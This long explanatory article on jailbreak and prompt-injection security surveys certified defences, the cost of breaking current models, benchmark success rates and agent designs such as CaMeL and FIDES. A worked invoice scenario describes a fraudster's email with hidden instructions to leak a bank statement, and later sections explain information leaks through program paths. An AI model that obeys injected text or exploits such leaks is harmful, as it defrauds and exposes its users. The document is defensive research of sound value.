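Voting can handle some replaced words as well as added ones, but it has similar limits. SmoothLLM, an early defence of this kind, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's replies. Its proof assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice, because success rates decline gradually as more characters change. It proposes a weaker assumption, that the attack fails with high probability. This is more realistic, but it is still an assumption,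 estimated from known attacks. It may not hold for a prompt that persuades the model with a story, since the story can still work with a few spelling mistakes.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, certify prompts against a limited number of changed tokens. Their system splits the prompt into a fixed part and a part that an attacker can change, deletes random tokens from copies of the changeable part, and takes a vote across the copies.

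A simplified calculation shows how such a vote gives a guarantee. Suppose each copy keeps 20 of 100 tokens and the attacker has replaced three. About 50.8% of the copies contain none of the replaced tokens, so the attacker can change at most 49.2% of the votes. The decision is therefore safe if it originally had more than 99.2% of them. With four replaced tokens, the attacker can affect 60% of the votes, and no majority is large enough to guarantee the decision. Keeping only five tokens per copy would allow for ten replaced ones, but five tokens are seldom enough to show what a prompt means.

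Cheng and colleagues reduced this problem by training Llama 3 to work with such gaps. The success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the system kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless prompts. The 1.2% was measured only against gradient-based attacks, whereas the proof covers any attack that changes no more than the certified number of tokens. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) addresses certificates for conversations with several turns.

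All these proofs start from an input whose correct treatment is known and a precise rule for how the attacker may change it. The rule must allow only changes that leave the correct treatment the same. Adding 20 tokens of nonsense to a harmful request leaves it harmful, but replacing 20 well-chosen words could make it harmless. If the attacker may write any text at all, the proof needs a definition that separates every harmful text from every harmless one, and a program that could apply that definition quickly and correctly would already be a perfect filter.

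## What it costs to break current systems

No proof guarantees security against an attacker who can write any text, so testers have to measure how well chatbots and agents resist attacks. They estimate how many expert hours, dollars or attempts a successful attack takes. The best-defended systems have become much harder to break since 2024, but at least one model from 2026 can still be broken for less than $100.

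### Hours of expert work

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since late 2023. Its staff pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, they found one in every system whose safeguards they tested. The jailbroken systems answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

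In two tests six months apart, experts tried to make two leading systems answer questions about biological misuse. They broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. The second took them more than 7 hours and required inventing a new universal jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies about the institute's work, gives more examples of this unevenness. One model took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took between 30 minutes and 5 hours. Companies concentrate their defences on a few severe harms, and a filter can be stricter on a subject that few people ask about for harmless reasons. Models with public weights are the hardest to protect, because anyone can cheaply remove the refusal training and run the model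 without filters, and the developer can't fix copies that other people hold.

Expert hours measure the work of finding an attack, which only has to be done once. The first system took only 10 minutes to break because someone else had already published the method. If the method used on the second system leaked, the next attacker would also need only minutes, until the developer blocked it. How quickly a developer finds and fixes jailbreaks therefore matters, as well as how long each one takes to find.

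### A price in dollars

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks down into their basic techniques and built a toolkit that automatically recombines them. It then ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models, asking for help with chemical, biological, cyber and other attacks. The estimates assume the attacker uses this toolkit.

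| Model | Universal jailbreaks | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Found | $58 for an attack that worked in every domain, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Found | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found | Above $14,000 |

For the two strongest models, $14,000 is the estimated minimum cost of finding a universal jailbreak with this kind of search, if one exists. The toolkit only recombines known techniques, so an expert with a new idea might spend much less. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, and it describes the ranking as a minimum standard that does not certify any model as secure. The estimate also depends on the three-quarters threshold, which excludes a method that works on 70% of requests.

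These results are compatible with the institute's finding that every system could be broken. The institute's experts invent attacks and spend hours refining them, while FAR.AI's headline prices are for an attacker who makes little effort. The two groups also tested different models.

A cost of $14,000 might stop a lone amateur, but a criminal group could easily afford it. Someone whom Fable 5 refuses can also break Grok 4.5 for $58 instead, so strong safeguards on one model protect the public mainly where models that are easier to break can't give equally useful help. The institute similarly argues that safeguards on the most capable models can delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives society time to prepare.

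Answers that are cheap to obtain may not be dangerous. The institute cautions that its compliance measure does not assess whether an answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Anthropic made this argument when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, the company replied that some of the published outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but outsiders can check whether the information was already public.

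### How filters raised the price

The institute attributes much of the recent progress to extra layers of defence, including better refusal training, faster fixes for known jailbreaks, and filters such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. Sharma and colleagues described the first version of these classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It might permit questions about how vaccines work and forbid instructions for making a disease spread more easily. A language model uses the list to write many example prompts and replies of both kinds, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks. The developers train two filters on these examples. One checks the prompt, and the other checks the reply as it is written and can stop it partway. To cover a new threat, the developers edit the list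 and generate new examples.

Outsiders invited by Anthropic spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A revised version reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

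The prototype's clean record did not carry over to the revised version, which people could use. In February 2025, Anthropic opened the revised version to the public for a week as a challenge with eight levels. Four of the 339 participants passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Davies says the institute also found attacks on constitutional classifiers and worked with Anthropic to fix them.

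Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) greatly reduced the extra computing the filters need, to about 1%. A very small classifier reads the main model's internal values and screens every conversation, and only suspicious conversations go to a larger filter. The larger filter evaluates the reply together with the prompt, because attackers had beaten the first version with replies that looked harmless by themselves. The filters refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or about 500 wrongful refusals per million harmless conversations, compared with about 3,800 added by the first version. In 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got the model to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

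For a time, Anthropic improved resistance and usefulness together, much as better training did for image classifiers, but some conflict between the two remains. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its testing had found no jailbreak of critical severity in Fable 5.1. The model's cyber filters raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but they still blocked some harmless work.

Good filters can also hide a weakness in the model behind them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's latest flagship model with and without its filters, including requests for help in evading biological screening. With the full production safeguards, every version refused all of these requests. With the filters off, an early version rarely refused them, unlike earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all even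 without filters. Testing only the complete system would have missed the problem in the early version, and an attacker who got past its filters would have met almost no further resistance.

### How repeated attempts add up

For prompt injection, developers usually report how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. In November 2025, the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic's safety report on the model) gave success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred. The benchmark came from Gray Swan, an AI security testing company.

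If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 4.7%, the formula predicts a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 99% chance in a hundred. The measured rates are lower because some scenarios are harder to attack than others. They almost exactly match a simple model in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the other 37%.

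| Attempts | Same chance everywhere | 63% of scenarios vulnerable, 37% immune | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 34% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63.0% |

The good fit doesn't prove that 37% of the scenarios are immune. If each attempt in those scenarios had a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the success rate after a hundred attempts would rise only from 63.0% to 63.3%, a difference too small to notice. After 10,000 attempts, it would reach 86%.

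Attempts can also resemble one another. If an attacker sends ten versions of one trick and the model recognises the trick, all ten are likely to fail, so they reveal less than ten different ideas would.

Anthropic has since switched to a newer Gray Swan benchmark because its models had reached or nearly reached the best possible score on the old one. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios in which an attacker uses an injection to try to cause serious harm, such as leaking private data or moving money. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives these results.

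| Model | Measured, 1 attempt | Measured, 15 attempts | Predicted for 15 by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

The drop from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 measures progress, at least against these attacks. The drop from 4.7% for Opus 4.5 to 0.2% for Opus 5 can't be read the same way, because the two figures come from benchmarks with different attacks. The comparison between companies is less even, because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its rivals' models through their public services, which may include some. It also left Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the direct comparison, because contestants had developed some of the benchmark's attacks against that model.

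The relevant column depends on the attack. An attacker targeting one company can try again after each failure, so the rate for many attempts matters. An attacker who hides an injection on a popular web page needs only one attempt per visitor. If 10,000 agents read the page and the single-attempt rate of 0.2% applies to them, about 20 will follow the injection.

### Averages can hide one weak spot

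A low average success rate can combine one scenario in which attacks sometimes succeed with many in which they never do. In Anthropic's test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. It succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, or about 15 of 2,800, against Opus 5 with extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it acts. All the successes came from one scenario, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time.

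The average would badly mislead an operator whose product resembles the weak scenario. But "one scenario in 14" could needlessly alarm an operator whose product resembles the other 13. Useful reports therefore give both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success.

Results on the same kind of test can change quickly. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time in a system operated through its screen. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages equal 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so Anthropic may have used the same scenarios as in July, when Opus 5 failed in only one. In a restricted coding environment, no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts.

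### What zero successes can establish

Anthropic's browser test allowed ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios, using injections written by professional testers. Without safeguards, at least one attempt succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 scenarios. None succeeded with auto mode, a setting that adds a filter that looks for injected instructions in what the agent reads and another that blocks dangerous actions.

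Zero observed successes don't imply a rate of zero. If the true rate were 2.3% per scenario, the chance of seeing no success in 129 independent scenarios would be

0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 5%.

At the usual 95% confidence level, the test rules out success rates above about 2.3% but not lower ones. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of scenarios, so reducing it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 scenarios with no successes.

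Ten attempts at one scenario aren't ten independent tests, so counting all 1,290 attempts would make the limit too low, at about 0.23%. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded about four times in ten in 11 scenarios and never in the other 118. Success evidently depends much more on the scenario than on chance variation between attempts.

Even the 2.3% limit applies only to attacks and situations like those in the test. It is calculated as if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, but Anthropic chose them, and real attackers also choose their own.

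Two layers also give less protection than they seem to if they share weaknesses. Suppose each filter in auto mode misses 5% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, 0.25% of attacks get past both, but if both miss the same attacks, 5% do. Anthropic designed the two filters to fail independently by having one inspect incoming text and the other inspect actions. That makes shared mistakes less likely, but the result of zero in this test comes from too small a sample to measure how often they occur.

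### The newest models, and one model under five tests

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is a benchmark that covers several of the newest models. PromptArmor, a security company, takes realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and adds injections based on attacks that its researchers have discovered. The injections try to steal data, install ransomware or tamper with systems. With five attempts, they succeeded at these rates:

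| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The margins of error are wide enough that the order of neighbouring models near the top could be chance, but not the differences between the top of the ranking, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5. The results also support a claim in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injection significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview gives no rates for this comparison, but OpenAI did publish figures for another model, GPT-6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks on the ranking of its instructions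 and 97.13% of injections in outside material. About one injection in 35 therefore succeeded, compared with one direct attack in 10,000.

PromptArmor says that its benchmark is the only known one on which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, a buyer who relied on the other benchmarks would have seen an attack success rate of zero for a model that newer attacks can beat.

Attack success rates depend heavily on the test, as the results for Opus 5 show. The table gives the share of scenarios or test cases in which an attacker succeeded at least once. For Anthropic's own tests, it uses the results with extended thinking.

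| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Attempts allowed | Success without extra safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, attacks collected in early 2026 | 15 | 2.0% | Not tested |
| Coding, automated attacker | 200 | 13 of 40 (33%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Operating a computer, automated attacker | 200 | 1 of 14 (7%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Browser, professional testers' attacks | 10 | 11 of 129 (9%) | 0 of 129 |
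| FrontierBreach | 5 | 10.0% | Not tested |

No single figure here is Opus 5's injection rate, because each depends on the number of attempts, the tasks and how well the attacks suited the model. In the coding test, the automated attacker had trained on the same scenarios but against older models, so an attacker trained against Opus 5 itself might do better. Real attackers, however, seldom know the exact system they are attacking, and repeated failures may expose them, so they might do worse. It is hard to know which effect is larger.

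### Whether capability or longer reasoning helps

In data from a public competition run with Gray Swan, differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the differences in models' resistance to attack. The UK AI Security Institute compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found an R² of 0.097. Davies recalls that people working on jailbreaks once hoped more capable models would be harder to trick.

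The relationship between capability and robustness was weakly positive, so capability may help a little. But the institute concluded that robustness depends mainly on how much effort companies put into defences. GPQA is also only a rough measure of capability, as Davies acknowledges. And comparing finished models can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of the care each company took.

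Later results are also mixed. Among the three versions of GPT-5.6, the most capable was the hardest to attack on the newer Gray Swan benchmark. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. But Claude Sonnet 5, from Anthropic's cheaper line, resisted injection better than Opus 5 in the coding and browser tests. Anthropic had announced a record low attack success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark for the powerful Claude Mythos 5, yet without safeguards the model failed in 71 of the 129 browser scenarios. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in training.

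The institute adds that a more capable model can even be easier to attack if its filters don't keep up, for example when an attacker uses a language or code that the model can interpret but the filters can't. Ball and colleagues' cipher experiment showed the same gap between a model and its filters.

Anthropic's tests also compare the same models with and without extended thinking. The table gives the share of injection attempts that succeeded without extra safeguards.

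| Test | Opus 5: with / without thinking | Opus 4.8: with / without | Sonnet 5: with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% / 0.41% | 7.03% / 17.44% | 0.31% / 0.29% |
| Operating a computer | 0.54% / 0.39% | 7.14% / 6.21% | 2.25% / 6.04% |
| Browser | 3.70% / 4.30% | 31.5% / 17.8% | 0.93% / 1.01% |

Thinking lowered the rate in four comparisons and raised it in five, though several of the differences are too small to mean much. For Opus 4.8, it more than halved the rate in coding but nearly doubled it in the browser. An operator can't assume that thinking helps and has to test it on the intended task.

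### How close the problem is to a practical solution

The best-defended systems are already strong against people who copy known tricks, though this does not mean the problem is nearly solved. In the best recent results, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in two leading models, Anthropic's filters now add little overhead, and auto mode stopped every attack in the browser test. Most attackers are not experts, and many will give up or choose an easier target well before spending 7 hours or $14,000.

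PromptArmor argues that such results make models look more resistant than they are, because most benchmarks use simplified tasks and attacks that no longer work on leading systems. PromptArmor sells security products, so it benefits if customers believe this, and it selects attacks that succeed. But Anthropic also warns that fixed collections of attacks can give false reassurance, and it retired one benchmark because the scores no longer distinguished between its models. The results for Opus 5 also fit PromptArmor's claim. PromptArmor's attacks succeeded five times as often in five attempts as Gray Swan's older attacks did in fifteen, although the two tests also used different tasks.

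Resistance to jailbreaks is also a poor predictor of resistance to prompt injection. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that FAR.AI could not break, yet a third of PromptArmor's injections succeeded against it. A jailbreak filter can screen for a few dangerous subjects, but an injected instruction may be as ordinary as a request to forward a file.

Davies thought that defenders were still "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries, because the institute's attackers had improved each time the defences did. Defences have improved in the year or so since, but that assessment still fits the evidence better than the claim that the problem is nearly solved, because the strongest recent results come from tests with limited attempts, known techniques or a small set of scenarios. Fewer people can now break the best systems, since doing so increasingly takes skill, money or patience,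 but a new method can make it easy again until the developer responds.

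## Building systems that treat model output as untrusted

Since nobody can guarantee how a model will respond to crafted text, a safer approach is to limit what can happen when it responds badly. The designer assumes that an attacker may have written any of the model's output, and uses deterministic controls to decide which outputs take effect. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. A filter that catches 99% of attacks doesn't meet this standard. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security, because attackers look for the 1% that gets through.

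### An assistant that pays invoices

The office manager in the earlier example asks an assistant to pay this month's invoices. In the simplest design, a single model receives her request and the emails, and it can search the mailbox, send messages, open web pages and pay any bank account.

A fraudster sends an email that looks like a €4,800 invoice from the firm's paper supplier but gives the fraudster's account number. The email also contains an order, hidden in white text on a white background, to forward the latest bank statement to an outside address. If the model acts on both, the firm loses the money and exposes the statement, because nothing else checks what the assistant does. Some designs stop the hidden order, which adds an action the manager never requested, but not the false account number, which alters an action she did request.

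### Fewer tools and narrower permissions

The simplest remedy is least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access it needs. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from the software security nonprofit OWASP, lists three common faults in agents: tools they don't need, permissions broader than the task, and freedom to take high-impact actions without approval. Excessive agency ranks third on OWASP's 2026 list, up from sixth in 2025, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

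The invoice assistant doesn't need to send email or open web pages, so its developer can leave those tools out and give it read-only access to the mailbox. OWASP also recommends that the systems an agent uses check permissions themselves, so that the model never decides what it may do. The payment service, which is ordinary software, could therefore be set to pay only accounts on a list of approved suppliers, up to €5,000 per invoice and €20,000 a month.

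The fraudster's email now fails even if the model follows it completely, because the assistant has no tool for sending the statement and the payment service rejects the fraudster's account. An approved supplier could still inflate its own invoices up to the limit, and someone has to add each new supplier to the list by hand. For a job this narrow, these restrictions may be all the protection the firm needs. More elaborate designs are useful when an assistant must also send messages or deal with people nobody has approved in advance.

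Removing the sending tool also breaks up what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can leak data to whoever wrote the content. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) similarly describes an attacker as needing a source (a way to influence the agent) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). If the firm needs an assistant that also sends email, it can use one agent to read outside mail and another to send messages. This split fails if the reader passes free text to the sender, because the text can carry the injection. The split also doesn't protect against the false account number, since a wrong payment requires no private data.

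### Checking output before other programs use it

Even an assistant with few tools produces text that other programs process. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* recommends treating the model like any other user and checking the text it produces. The right check depends on which program receives the text.

| Destination | What crafted output could do | Check in ordinary code |
|---|---|---|
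| Browser page that shows a summary | Run a script, or load an image whose web address carries private data to the fraudster | Display markup as plain text, and allow links and images only from approved sites |
| Command shell | Run any command the assistant has permission to run | Replace the shell with tools that each do one fixed thing |
| Accounting database | Add commands to an invoice number | Use a parameterised query |
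| File path for a saved attachment | Overwrite a file in another folder | Let code choose the name and folder |
| Template for payment confirmations | Put a script or a phishing link in mail that the firm sends | Convert markup to plain text, and remove links |

These checks keep the model's output from becoming a command, but they can't tell whether an account number is the right one.

### Two models with a program between them

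Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a design for agents that need powerful tools. It uses a privileged model, which has the tools but never receives outside text, and a quarantined model, which reads outside text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes information between them. The invoice task would run like this:

1. The privileged model receives the manager's request and asks for the supplier's latest email.
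2. The controller fetches the email, stores it under the name MAIL, and gives the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model requests the account number and the amount from MAIL. The controller sends the email to the quarantined model and stores its answers as ACCOUNT and AMOUNT.
4. The privileged model issues the command to pay AMOUNT to ACCOUNT, and the controller fills in the values.

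The hidden order reaches only the quarantined model, which can't send anything, so the bank statement is safe. But the quarantined model also reads the false account number, and the controller sends the payment to that account. Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in 2025, using an example in which an attacker changes the address an assistant sends a document to.

The design prevents outside text from adding actions to the plan, as long as the privileged model never receives that text, but the planned actions may still use the wrong values. Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and worse to use, and a single programming mistake that lets text through removes the protection.

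Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, give an idea of how much this separation achieves. They used the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which injected instructions try to misuse an agent's tools, and paired each of 16 tasks with nine attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs an action that the plan for the user's task would never include, so fixing the plan in advance is generally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan already includes the action the attacker needs. The false account number is an example, because the assistant was going to make a payment anyway.

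### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps the two models but adds a check on values. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, such as this simplified one:

```
mail = find_latest_email("paper supplier")
account = ask_quarantined_model("account number", mail)
amount = ask_quarantined_model("amount due", mail)
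pay(account, amount)
```

As Willison explains, a special interpreter runs the program and records which values each new value came from. The email is untrusted, so the account number and amount taken from it are too. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy written in ordinary code. If the policy allows payments only to known accounts, the interpreter stops at the last line and either blocks the payment or asks the manager. The hidden order fails as before, because the privileged model wrote the program without reading the email.

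CaMeL aims to guarantee that outside text can't change the program's steps, and that no value reaches a tool if a policy forbids it. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give its completion rate on all of AgentDojo as 67%. Garby and colleagues reran the banking part with two newer models. With policies on, no attack succeeded in 588 completed runs, but CaMeL finished only 37.5% of the tasks without an attack. With policies off, it finished 67% with one model and 71% with the other, and 5 of 622 attacks succeeded.

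On this benchmark, separating the two models provided most of the protection. The policies blocked the few remaining attacks but greatly reduced the number of tasks completed. However, the attackers hadn't adapted their injections to CaMeL. An attacker who knew that policies were off would concentrate on changing values, so 5 in 622 probably understates the risk. The completion rates are also uncertain by 20 percentage points or more in either direction, because there were only 16 tasks.

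CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured this on AgentDojo, where the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with an undefended agent.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system. Information-flow control labels data by origin and sensitivity, and blocks actions that would combine labels in forbidden ways. In FIDES, each piece of data carries an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it.

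When FIDES combines data, the result is untrusted if any part of it is, and only people allowed to read every part may read the result. If the manager and the accountant may read the bank statement, and the manager and the supplier may read a contract, then only the manager may read a message based on both. FIDES uses the labels to enforce two rules:

- An action with consequences may go ahead only if trusted data led to it.
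- Information may go to a recipient only if everyone who would receive it is allowed to read it.

Reading one untrusted email would normally make everything the agent does afterwards untrusted, which would block every later payment. FIDES avoids this by storing the email under a name and giving the planning model only the name. The planner can have a quarantined model extract details from the email, as in Willison's design. It can also limit that model's answer to a restricted form, such as yes or no to "Does this email contain an invoice?", and use the answer to choose its next step. An attacker may be able to change the answer, but can't use a yes or no to pass instructions to the planner.

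The hidden order therefore never reaches the planner. If the assistant tried to send the bank statement to the fraudster for some other reason, the confidentiality rule would stop it. The false account number keeps its untrusted label, so a policy that requires a trusted payee blocks the payment. The designer can still allow the policy to accept an amount from the email.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on all four parts of AgentDojo. Without policies, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With policies, none succeeded against either, so the two differed mainly in how many tasks they could still complete. The table gives completion rates without attacks.

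| Part of AgentDojo | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

These results are for GPT-4o, a model from 2024 that often mishandled the stored names. With o1, a better reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, so current models would probably do even better. But a better model can't complete tasks that the policies forbid.

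The amount of extra computation depends on the kind of agent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both systems to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The version based on CaMeL added 1.88 times the tokens of an undefended agent, and the version based on FIDES added 29.6 times, because it sent the planner the full history at every step. Some attacks that changed what appeared on the screen still got through.

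### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compiled six designs of this kind and worked through ten applications to show what each design allows and prevents. The table shows how the designs apply to the invoice assistant.

| Pattern | How the assistant would work | What the fraudster's email could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns the manager's request into one of a few fixed commands and never receives the results | Nothing through the model, though the fixed commands need their own checks |
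| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any email | Change the account number or the amount |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and answers only whether it is an invoice | Pass itself off as an invoice |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans, and a quarantined model reads the email | Change the account number or the amount |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the account number or the amount, unless a policy checks them |
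| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | As much as before, because this pattern guards against injections in the user's own prompt |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email and calendar assistant should rarely need untrusted text to choose or order its actions, so it would lose little usefulness by planning them before reading that text. They warn that a hijacked model could still hide private data in an outgoing reply, for example in invisible characters. They also doubt that a general-purpose agent, which has to handle any task, can offer reliable safety guarantees with current kinds of language models.

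The invoice task is narrow enough that a system could combine several patterns. A quarantined model could return only an invoice number and an amount, both in a fixed format. Ordinary code would match them to an order the firm had placed and take the account number from the supplier list. At worst, the fraudster's email could then cause the firm to pay the real paper supplier for a real order.

### What still gets through

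An attacker can cause harm without triggering any forbidden action. Suppose the manager also asks for a summary of her mail. The fraudster's email could make the quarantined model report that the paper supplier has changed banks and that the accountant has confirmed the new account. Displaying a summary breaks no rule, and the manager may then change the supplier list herself. Costa and colleagues accept that an email could corrupt a summary in FIDES, for example by making it empty. A policy that also requires trusted values would prevent this only by blocking summaries of outside mail.

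Policies can also be wrong. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. In the FIDES tests, the agent sometimes judged transactions by the amount alone, which was labelled trusted, and changed the password without reading the untrusted description. The policy allowed this, although an outsider who pays money into an account chooses the amount as well as the description. CaMeL needs a policy for every tool, and Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, expect firms with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules.

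Information can leak through the path a program takes as well as through the data it sends. Garby and colleagues found an example in CaMeL. A program sets a public variable to "rich" and changes it only if a secret bank balance is at or below some threshold. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when the program changes it, so if the balance is high, the variable stays public and the program may email it to an outsider. They also found that CaMeL restarts failed programs from an ordinary loop that doesn't track which data is secret. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt can depend on a secret, so each restart can reveal one bit. Twenty restarts would be enough to distinguish about a million possible balances.

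To exploit either leak, an attacker has to get suitable code into the program, which is difficult if only the manager's request shapes the program. But Tallam and Miller point out that phishing can trick users into supplying a malicious request. They add that loop counts, error messages and timing can also reveal secrets. FIDES ignores what the order of tool calls reveals, because Costa and colleagues judged that tracking it would block too many useful actions.

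Garby and colleagues built a system that tracks such flows and proved in Lean that its rules hold for every program written in its language. The proof does not rule out a limited leak of information through whether a program finishes.

The hardest cases are tasks in which the user wants the agent to do what an outside text says. Costa and colleagues counted 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks as requiring the agent to choose its actions or its answer based on what it reads. Strict policies block many of these tasks. Garby and colleagues' agent can make exceptions by declaring, while it writes its plan and before it reads any outside data, that it will trust a particular value, such as the account number in a named file. With these exceptions, it completed 75% of the banking tasks using either GPT-5.2 or Qwen3.7-plus. Without them, it completed 62.5% using Qwen3.7-plus.

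Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. If no exceptions are allowed, the agent blocks this attack but also can't do the task. Garby and colleagues regard such cases as the limit of information-flow defences, because CaMeL had failed on the same task.

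### When people approve without reading

Several of these designs ask the user when a policy blocks an action. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and later measurements support this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show carelessness.

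Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

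Anthropic was justifying its decision to replace most prompts with this classifier, and the testers had no projects of their own to lose. The classifier is also probabilistic, and it missed 7% of a set of artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, even after Anthropic had strengthened it. The experiment is still good evidence that frequent prompts are a weak safeguard, because most people approved plainly dangerous commands.

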